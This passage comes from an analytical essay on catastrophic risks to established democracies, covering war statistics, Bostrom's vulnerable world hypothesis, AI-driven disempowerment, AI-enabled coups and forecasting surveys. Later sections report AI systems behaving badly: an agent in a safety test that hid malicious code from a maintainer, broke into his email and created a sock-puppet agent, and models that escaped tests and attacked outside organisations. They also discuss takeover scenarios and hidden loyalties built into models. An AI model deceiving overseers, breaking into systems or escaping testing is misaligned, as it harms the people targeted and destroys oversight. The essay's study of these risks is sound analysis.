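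Suppose, roughly in line with the data, that each tenfold increase in deaths makes wars a third as common. From 95 wars with at least 1,000 deaths, we would expect 95/3⁴, or about one, with at least 10 million, and the data contain one. The 95 wars span 181 years, so a war of that size should begin about once every 155 years. The chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without one would be 59%, even if nothing about the world had changed.

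The same pattern makes averages misleading. Wars that are ten times as deadly but a third as common kill more than three times as many people in the long run. Most deaths therefore come from the few largest wars, and a record without the worst of them makes war look much safer than it is. The pattern may not continue indefinitely, since a war cannot kill more people than exist, and nuclear weapons may have made great wars both rarer and deadlier.

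*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) found that the post-war peace was not unusual under a model in which the underlying risk of war never changes. In Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset explains that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before the sizes and dates of wars alone could show that the risk had changed. A model that also included who was fighting, where and why might need less time. His data stop in 2003, before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which has killed hundreds of thousands of people.

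Clauset's result does not refute Pinker. If the risk of a war with 10 million deaths had halved in 1945, the chance of 81 years without one would be 77% instead of 59%, so the evidence would favour a decline by only 1.3 to 1. A real decline could therefore go undetected for generations. Pinker's case must rest mostly on reasons to expect fewer wars, such as trade, nuclear deterrence and the spread of democracy. The evidence for peace between democracies supports the last of these, but it has little bearing on war between the United States and China or Russia.

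### The urn of inventions

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom asks whether humanity's luck with new technologies will last. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom writes that "we have just been lucky" and does not credit wise policy.

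His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but the physicist Leo Szilard could not have known this would be so when he thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If the easy method had worked, governments could hardly have kept it secret or banned glass and metal, and a few people in every large population would have used it.

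Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over ten years. Bostrom describes four ways technology could lead to such devastation.

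| Type of danger | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|
| Small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Homemade nuclear bombs |
| Powerful states gain by striking first | Weapons that could destroy all of an enemy's missiles |
| Many people each do a little harm | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C |
| An invention has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

The hidden flaw has a real precedent. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to produce 6 megatons, and at most 8. It produced 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Before the first atomic test, scientists had calculated that it would not set fire to the atmosphere, and fortunately they made no such mistake in that calculation.

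Laplace's rule shows how little the record of past inventions can settle. Suppose historians count 1,000 major inventions and no black balls. The chance that the next one is black is then 1 in 1,002, but the chance of at least one in the next 1,000 is 50%, and it approaches certainty as the draws continue. The apparent strong support for Bostrom depends on Laplace's starting point, which gives no weight to the possibility that the urn contains no black balls. Someone who initially gave that possibility a 20% chance would be 99.6% sure of it after 1,000 safe draws, and would put the risk from the next 1,000 at only 0.2%. Bostrom regards his vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

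Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a reason to distrust both calculations. Past safety is weak evidence when the danger comes from new knowledge. Even if some simple arrangement of ordinary materials could destroy the world, it might never have happened by accident, because only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements have occurred by chance. A scientist who understands the materials can search directly for a dangerous one. Nielsen imagines a planet covered in magnesium sand under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Fire would be almost unknown there, and its inhabitants might feel entirely safe until their chemists learned how to start one, which would then burn across the planet.

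Ćirković offers a more hopeful reply to Bostrom in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He argues that inventors don't work blindly, because technologies build on one another. Researchers could therefore map which technologies are within reach and identify the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. Bostrom partly accepts this, since he suggests slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Ćirković admits that the map would be extremely complex. Malicious people could also use it to find dangerous technologies, unless its makers could keep parts of it secret.

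Other critics point out that new technology can protect people as well as threaten them. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that cheap vaccines or masks could defeat an engineered virus without mass surveillance. One reader answered that inventing a defence is not enough, because people may have to use it everywhere and all the time, while an attacker has to succeed only once. Another objected that if vaccines could stop the virus, it would not be a black ball in Bostrom's sense. That is correct, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because we can't call a technology a black ball until we know that ordinary defences would fail.

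The most serious objection is to the measures Bostrom thinks would be needed. He argues that a general ability to survive black balls would require very effective policing and strong global governance. He describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and estimates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He doesn't claim that it should be built whatever the drawbacks, and says that a full assessment would have to weigh dangers he barely discusses. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, another forum post, argues that worldwide surveillance would make permanent totalitarian rule more likely. Ćirković adds that oppression can create people who want to destroy civilisation, so surveillance might increase their number.

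Liberal democracies face a particular difficulty because limits on policing are part of what makes them liberal. If the hypothesis is true and only constant surveillance would work, they could avoid one catastrophe only by risking another. They could protect themselves and stay liberal if vaccines, controls on dangerous materials or closer checks on a few laboratories would be enough.

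## Would advanced AI break the historical pattern?

Every democracy so far has governed a country that needed its citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. If artificial intelligence could do most of this instead, governments and rich people would have less reason to share power, and the record of democracies would be a poorer guide to their future. AI could also create dangers faster than elections and legislatures can deal with them. Either problem could arise without the other, since citizens could lose their power gradually, or keep it and still see their country ruined by a danger that developed too fast.

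### Why elites gave up power

Garfinkel's doubts about democracy's long-run future come partly from Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the rich extend the vote to prevent a revolt. In his account, industrialisation reduced what the rich stood to lose from this concession. Landowners could lose everything if poor voters divided up their estates, but a factory is hard to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also gained from tax-funded schools because they needed educated workers. Industrialisation also made it more dangerous to refuse the vote, because workers in crowded cities could organise easily, a strike could disrupt a whole chain of suppliers, and governments that wanted mass armies had to keep ordinary men willing to serve.

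Garfinkel thinks that full automation would undo most of this:

1. Machines do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, so human labour loses most of its value.
2. People gain nothing by striking or refusing to join the army, and automated police can suppress their protests.
3. Owners no longer profit from having an educated population.
4. Most people live on welfare payments and vote for heavy taxes on the owners, who now have more to lose from democracy.
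5. The rich therefore have little reason to accept democracy and a strong reason to resist it.

In the earlier invented example, handouts averaging 20 a year could not buy off poor people who stood to gain 50 from a revolt. If automated police reduced the value of a revolt to 10, the handouts would be enough and nobody would need to share power.

This explains why elites might refuse to create a democracy, but in established democracies they would have to take the vote away, and a failed attempt could lose them wealth. Suppose democracy costs the rich 60 a year in taxes. A successful coup would save them that money, and a failed one would cost them another 240 a year in confiscated wealth. A coup is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 80%. If mass unemployment raises the tax bill to 160, the threshold falls to 60%. So automation could make coups more tempting, as well as more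 likely to succeed.

Garfinkel accepts that the model leaves out culture and fails to explain many historical cases. Sophia and Arslan, who reviewed research on the origins of democracy for a German AI safety programme, describe some of those cases. English barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta in 1215, centuries before industrialisation. Britain gave all men over 21 the vote after they had fought and made weapons in the First World War, which fits the model well. But it gave the vote only to some women over 30, although most women who had supported the war effort were younger. Most historians give the suffragettes' campaign more credit for that reform than women's war work.

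Sophia and Arslan also report that democracy is more durable in V-Dem's data where there is an active civil society, the rule of law and well-organised political parties. None of these depends directly on the market value of people's labour. For example, a judge can rule in favour of an unemployed plaintiff, though someone still has to enforce the ruling.

### Losing influence without a coup

Citizens could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if AI improves gradually and no AI system ever tries to take control. Their argument has roughly five steps:

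1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work.
2. Competition pushes firms and governments to replace people with AI, and those that refuse fall behind.
3. People lose their wages, and with them much of their influence as workers, customers and taxpayers.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, AI companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.
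5. People eventually become unable to change course, and may even struggle to secure food and land.

The importance of human work is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century. States rely on citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials use their own judgement in applying the law. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might still vote, but politicians would depend on AI systems to work out which laws to pass and even what the existing law means.

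Such a society could be rich. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers earn 60. AI raises output to 1,000 while wages fall to 50, and the government takes a fifth of the remaining 950 and gives it to current and former workers. Including wages, they now have 240 units, four times as much as before, but their share of the economy has fallen from 60% to 24%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and warn that prosperity could hide it.

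They also think that redistribution doesn't solve the problem. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and willing to cooperate. If the government instead pays citizens an income from AI profits, they depend on it, and it can threaten to stop paying.

This argument's weakest assumption is that people will do too little to stop the process. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would slow the process down. Workers, churches, parties and frightened parents are unlikely to just watch while they lose control of their country. They might react before the technology even arrives, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as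 the default, but it doesn't make the future safe. Jedlička expects that fear of AI could itself cause serious social conflict. Resistance would also have to come while people still had enough leverage to make it work.

### Seizing power with AI

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a more abrupt danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. It requires neither mass unemployment nor an AI with its own ambitions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

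1. Anyone who wants to seize power has so far needed the help of many people, who could refuse.
2. Advanced AI could do the work of soldiers, officials, hackers and strategists.
3. A head of state could order AI systems that obey only him, a developer could secretly build such loyalty into systems that others use, or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves.
4. Any of these would let a small group take over a country, by force or by dismantling its checks and balances.
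5. The same AI systems could then keep the group in power.

The need for helpers has made it harder to seize power. In August 1991, a coup by hardline Soviet officials in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because army and KGB units would not storm the Russian parliament. Suppose a plot needs 500 people, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.7%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to 90%.

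AI systems could also refuse illegal orders if their makers trained them to. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so a model that reliably refused might protect a democracy better than human soldiers, some of whom will usually obey. But a hidden loyalty would also affect every copy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers to let outsiders check for it and to share access to powerful systems among several institutions. The third step seems the most open to question, because it depends on whether competing companies, security staff and auditors would notice, but it is also the step governments can do the most about.

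### The liberal reply

Goldstein and Salib think all these stories neglect what liberal institutions would do in response. Voters don't want to starve, and democracies already tax the rich to help the poor. If AI replaced most workers, the demand for redistribution would come from nearly everyone rather than from a poor minority. People could then spend the redistributed money, and firms would keep producing what people wanted, even if AI did the work.

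Goldstein and Salib also doubt that wages would collapse. Suppose an AI system can do ten hours of an accountant's work in one hour, but could earn $1,000 in that hour by doing research. Its owner would do better to pay a human accountant up to $100 an hour and keep the AI on research. This holds only while the AI has something more valuable to do. If the AI could earn only $10 an hour from other work, the accountant could earn at most $1 an hour. They accept that wages could also fall if AI competed with people for scarce resources that people need to live.

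Goldstein and Salib's most important disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is over whether a state funded by AI would behave like an oil state. The Gulf monarchies get much of their income from oil and depend little on taxes, so they can ignore their citizens, and a state living on AI profits might do the same. Goldstein and Salib reply that this misreads the theory of such "rentier" states, which applies only to income that a small part of the population collects from abroad. The Gulf states own their oil. If private citizens owned the AI, the government would need their cooperation to collect taxes, much as it needs workers' cooperation today. Norway has plenty of oil, but its government still answers to voters.

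They argue that even if a single company owned all the AI, a leader who needed a majority could easily tax, regulate or confiscate it and share the proceeds. They think much depends on whether AI belongs to the government, a few competing companies, the general public or the AI systems themselves, and that Kulveit and colleagues say too little about this.

They suggest that new weapons might make a revolt by citizens more dangerous to rulers, though this is an unpleasant reassurance. AI systems with their own goals might also come into conflict with a would-be dictator and demand a share of the wealth, but that would help only if people could trust the AI systems more than the dictator.

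### Do votes count when labour doesn't?

The reply about oil is weaker than it looks, because whether the income comes from abroad matters less than how many people can interrupt it. In December 2002, managers and workers at Venezuela's state oil company joined a strike to force out President Hugo Chávez. Production collapsed, but Chávez dismissed about 18,000 employees, restored much of the output and stayed in office. A government that could run its data centres with a few loyal technicians would be in a stronger position than he was. Private ownership protects citizens only if the government can't take over the machines.

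Norway is a more hopeful case. It was already a rich and stable democracy when it found oil, so it is a better comparison for the established democracies than the Gulf states, which had never been democracies. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs their work, so we can't infer from it what would happen if their work were nearly worthless.

Few pensioners work or serve in the army, yet politicians in rich democracies are usually afraid to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. This is good evidence that people don't need to be economically useful to benefit from elections. But this too is only a partial test, because pensioners share their country with millions of workers and soldiers who would also object if the government cancelled an election.

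A vote has force because officials, police and soldiers obey whoever wins. Goldstein and Salib rely on this when they say voters could confiscate the wealth of an AI company. If the company also supplied the army's drones and the software that runs the ministries, it might be able to refuse. Goldstein and Salib are probably right that voters would demand an income and get one, at least at first. Whether the income would preserve voters' power is less certain, and would depend largely on whom the automated police and armies obeyed.

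The same issue arises with lock-in, in which one set of rulers or values becomes permanent. Goldstein and Salib note that the best-known argument for lock-in, by Finnveden and two others, assumes a "dominant institution" with unchallenged military and economic power. No such institution has ever existed. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights help prevent one, and Goldstein and Salib see no reason why the many groups in a liberal society would agree to create it.

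This is a strong argument against a permanent world government arising by consent, but a weaker one against it arising by force. China and Russia have few of these safeguards, and a company or government that got far enough ahead in AI might not need anyone's agreement. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to rule the world, which suggests that a temporary lead need not become permanent. A dictator could also end democracy in one country without dominating the world.

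### When there is too little time

Goldstein and Salib argue that democracies will be even more valuable in an uncertain future because they correct errors. Voters can remove a government when they see that things are going badly, even if they don't know which policy is best. But people have to notice the harm, agree on a remedy and carry it out before the damage becomes irreversible. AI could shorten the time available, though it could also speed up parts of the response.

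| Stage of the response | Without AI's help | With AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the harm | 12 months | 2 months |
| Agreeing on a remedy | 18 months | 15 months |
| Carrying it out | 10 months | 3 months |
| Total | 40 months | 20 months |

If the first harm comes 60 months before an irreversible one, either response is fast enough. If AI makes the danger develop five times as fast, the gap shrinks to 12 months and both responses are too slow. AI can monitor networks and draft laws quickly, but it can't do much to speed up an election, a court case or a negotiation between rival parties.

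One remedy is to agree on a response in advance, for instance by giving a regulator the power to halt a dangerous system within hours. This would greatly reduce the delay, but whoever held those emergency powers could abuse them. Another remedy is to slow the technology down, which gives every stage more time.

Error correction can also fail when change is slow. Kulveit and colleagues describe a relative disempowerment in which people grow richer while losing control, so they might see nothing to vote against until it is too late.

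### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and making the important decisions, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as an ordinary person trying to stop the American military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. Even if nobody did, he believes a takeover would more or less end human self-determination, and elections would then decide nothing important.

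His reason was that training rewards a system for getting a high score rather than for helping people, and that systems are learning to cheat. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes his main example, a safety test by Britain's AI Security Institute. To complete a task, an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It hid this from the project's maintainer, broke into the maintainer's email, and created a second agent that posed as a user and supported its request.

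The example shows that a system will sometimes deceive people to finish a task. That is alarming, but it doesn't show that the system sought power for any other purpose or could have resisted a serious attempt to shut it down. Christiano's forecast also depends on how quickly AI improves. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) would arrive within a year if developers didn't slow down. He thinks no current method has a better than even chance of controlling such a system.

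Christiano's estimates depend on how people respond. He told Patel that the risk of a takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. In Toronto, he put the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. A 50% risk over three years works out to about 21% a year, whereas 10% a year adds up to 27% over three years. The two estimates are compatible because the first is closer to a forecast and the second is closer to a warning. Christiano hopes that governments will slow development, but thinks the risk would remain very high even then.

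### Europe's first test

Two accidents in the summer of 2026 tested how a democratic government responds when AI causes limited harm. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 2 August, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against such companies.

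In October the office sent both companies formal requests for information. It had found that the documents they had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

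This is some evidence for the optimists. European politicians had written a law before the accidents, and officials began using it within about three months of getting their powers. The harm was small enough that everyone could learn from it. Nobody had to pass an emergency law or suspend anyone's rights.

But the response was slow compared with the pace of AI development. The Commission had proposed the act in April 2021, more than five years before the enforcement powers took effect. If the investigations open in January, they will begin about six months after OpenAI's disclosure, and any penalty will take longer. Christiano thinks there is a meaningful risk of a takeover within six to 12 months.

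The law may not apply, because it exempts research and both accidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the accidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but some lawyers doubt it. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as a test of whether the act covers models that escape before release. Coverage before release matters because a dangerous system could do its worst damage before any customer has used it.

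The size of the penalty is another weakness. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. For a company with yearly sales of $24 billion, the maximum fine is $720 million, while two months of lost sales would cost $4 billion. A company that expected safer testing to delay its products by two months might prefer to risk the fine. We can't yet tell from this case whether enforcement makes AI safer, because nobody knows what the companies will change as a result.

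### What Congress and the companies can do

The strictest European rule may matter less than what the United States does, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both American. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to bar companies from deploying the most advanced AI systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill shows that politicians from both parties took the danger seriously, but it has no force until it becomes law, and it will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027.

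Companies can act much faster than legislatures because a few executives can stop a project in a day. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic and had enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms. If a company later slowed down for safety, a rival or a foreign government could steal its methods and carry on. Christiano expects better security to take at least several months, possibly six to 12.

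Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but admits that few people share his view. Competition makes it hard for one company to pause alone. A company that is four months ahead of its rival and pauses for six will be two months behind when it resumes, unless the rival pauses too. If a company did pause, that would show only that it was willing to do so on that occasion. It might decide differently if a pause threatened its survival, or if its managers thought a less careful rival was about to overtake it.

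It is also unclear whether such a pause would count as part of the default. A company that stops work because it fears lawsuits or angry customers is responding to ordinary pressures. Christiano has spent much of his career on AI safety because he thinks the danger is unusually great, so if he persuaded OpenAI to pause, that would look more like a special intervention.

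## What probability can be put on it?

Most forecasts of catastrophe cover all of humanity. In the largest forecasting tournament on the subject, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster 9%. Very few forecasts cover established democracies specifically, so anyone who wants a probability for them has to combine estimates for separate dangers. The result depends heavily on how well they expect governments and firms to respond.

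### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on various dangers. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons, and they could win money by persuading others. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, lists the superforecasters' median forecasts of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

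| Cause | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Natural and engineered diseases | – | – | 1.8% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | 0.003% | 0.015% | 0.05% |
| Any cause | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |

The last row comes from a separate question. If the four dangers were independent, the chance of a catastrophe from at least one of them by 2100 would be 7.8%, so the superforecasters seem to have allowed a little for other causes. Their totals imply a hazard rate of about 0.11% a year up to 2030, 0.15% from then until 2050, and 0.11% for the rest of the century, so they evidently did not expect the danger to keep growing.

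Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The AI experts' median probability for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, nearly six times the superforecasters' figure.

Neither group changed the other's views much. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants mostly looked for evidence to support what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will learn the right answer for decades. People who worried most about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, several participants blamed the format, recalling hasty notes, feedback that took more than a week to arrive, and teams of mostly anonymous strangers. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

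A better format might not have brought the two sides closer together. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, Karger describes a follow-up with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The sceptics put the risk from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the concerned group put it at 25%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but hardly changed their minds. They also expected that learning the answer to even the most informative question they found about the years up to 2030 would, on average, close only about one of the 25 percentage points between them.

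The two groups agreed on more than those figures suggest, and much of their dispute was about timing. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a broader set of AI disasters within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

The way the institute recruited its experts may have made their estimates too high. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that community takes existential risk unusually seriously. The experts could still be right, since people who think a danger is great have good reason to study it, but they were not a random sample of scientists.

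### What the first results showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would achieve a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did so in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

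The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so these forecasters did not underestimate technology in general.

Someone who thinks the superforecasters were wrong about how fast AI will advance should probably raise their estimate of the risk, but this would not raise it to the experts' level. Hadshar reports that when the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement is about what happens once such AI exists.

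More practice might improve forecasts of AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt that tracked forecasts of AI test results from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated it.

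Accuracy on short-range questions shows whether forecasters can judge evidence and avoid overconfidence on such questions, but it has so far revealed little about whose forecasts for 2100 are right. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Applied to global catastrophe, that rule would be right every year until a catastrophe happened.

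The next set of forecasts, which can be checked in 2030, will not settle much about catastrophe either. Superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by then, and AI experts gave 0.35%, which is 35 times as high. But both groups gave more than a 99.6% chance that no such catastrophe happens, so that outcome would favour the superforecasters' estimate by only 1.003 to 1.

### Forecasts from 2026

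The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their forecasts from May and June. It uses the tournament's definition of catastrophe but covers two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

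| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. Forecasts that assume rapid progress may deserve more weight than they did a year ago. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May, the panel's experts and superforecasters both expected that the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 would take a person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had already passed three hours.

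All these figures concern human deaths, but the June survey also asked one question that bears much more directly on democracies. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of eight large democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. The eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada. Without that assumption, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two (now China and Russia).

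That 25% is far higher than the historical record suggests. If each country had Treisman's yearly risk of 1 in 3,000 and their fates were independent, the chance that two or more would fail by 2040 would be about 0.06%, roughly 400 times lower. India is more fragile than Treisman's figure implies, and rapid AI progress could strengthen surveillance and repression everywhere, as some panellists argued. But the question relies on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, which has a category of "hybrid regimes" between democracy and authoritarian rule, so two countries would have to fall all the way through that category in 14 years. The panel's experts also know more about AI than about why democracies fail. Their estimate seems too high unless AI breaks the historical pattern.

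Other surveys provide only indirect evidence. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed 447 strategists in late 2025 for *Welcome to 2036*, and 63% expected the world to be worse in ten years. Some foresaw a "democratic depression", but the world could get worse without coming close to a catastrophe.

### Building an estimate

An estimate for the democracies needs a precise outcome, which here is an event within 25 years that kills more than a tenth of the people in today's established democracies. The figures below are invented and more pessimistic than those of the superforecasters, who put the total risk for the whole world by 2050 at 3.85%.

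1. List the hazards. This example has three: a great war, an engineered pandemic and an AI disaster.
2. Give each a probability, assuming that protective effort stays at today's level. Say 5% for war, 4% for a pandemic and 10% for AI.
3. Combine them. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 95% × 96% × 90%, or 82%.
4. Adjust for the response that governments, firms and citizens would make by default. If it halves each risk, the chance becomes 97.5% × 98% × 95%, or 91%.
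5. Check whether the hazards depend on one another.

The difference between 82% and 91% comes entirely from the assumed response. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore agree on every hazard in step 2 and still reach very different answers.

| Effect of the default response on each risk | Chance of avoiding all three |
|---|---|
| Raises it by a quarter, for instance through an arms race | 78% |
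| None | 82% |
| Cuts it by a quarter | 86% |
| Halves it | 91% |
| Cuts it by three quarters | 95% |

There is a little evidence on how large a response to expect. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over five years, first if organisations took no additional measures and then if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". With these efforts, the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and from about 17% to 7% for reckless competition between developers. These percentages are high partly because the definition of catastrophe is loose, requiring only a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage.

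So these experts thought that sensible measures would roughly halve some of the largest risks, but they did not say how likely governments and firms are to adopt those measures. If the chance is 50%, the expected reduction in risk is a quarter, and the answer in the example falls from 91% to about 86%.

The June panel offers one clue about that chance. Its median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the American government ordered that foreign nationals lose access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't meet the panel's definition because the models were already public, but it shows that a government can act quickly. A restriction is only one kind of response, and it might not reduce the risk much.

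Another invented example tests the effect of dependence between the disasters. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a long confrontation between great powers, during which each of the three disasters is four times as likely as in calmer times. To keep the original averages of 5%, 4% and 10%, the risks in calmer times must be about 3%, 2.5% and 6%. The chance of avoiding all three disasters is then 89% without a confrontation and 59% with one, for a weighted average of 83%.

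That is hardly different from the 82% for independent hazards. Dependence barely changes the total when the separate probabilities already allow for it, but often they don't. A forecaster who imagined only calm times when choosing the three figures would report 89% and miss more than a third of the risk.

### Three common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to leave out a hazard. In 2024, the forecasting group Samotsvety tried to list everything that could lead to an existential catastrophe, then gave one of its highest probabilities to things it had not listed, which one member admitted was quite worrying. In the invented example, the list omits the quiet breakdown of most established democracies. If that counted as a catastrophe and had a 3% chance, the 91% would fall to 88%.

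Another mistake is to count the response twice. Tournament participants were forecasting what would happen, so their figures already include whatever response they expected. An analyst who halves the superforecasters' 4% for nuclear weapons because governments will act counts that action twice. Ord's figure for AI also allows for people's efforts, so reducing it for the same reason would repeat the mistake. Step 2 requires a probability that assumes no additional response.

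An estimate can also count the same hazard twice. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits two of their categories. If half of the 4% pandemic risk in the example comes from AI and is already included in the 10% AI risk, the chance of avoiding all three catastrophes rises from 82% to 84%.

Wrongly assuming that risks are independent distorts the total more when the list is long. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85%. But the same event could fall under many of the headings, and then the total might not be much higher than the largest single figure. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the total, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

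Experts' estimates are not independent either. In a 2020 database of published estimates, Aird warns that many of the experts listed had probably seen each other's figures or talked at length. If ten experts all say 10%, they may therefore be repeating one expert's guess.

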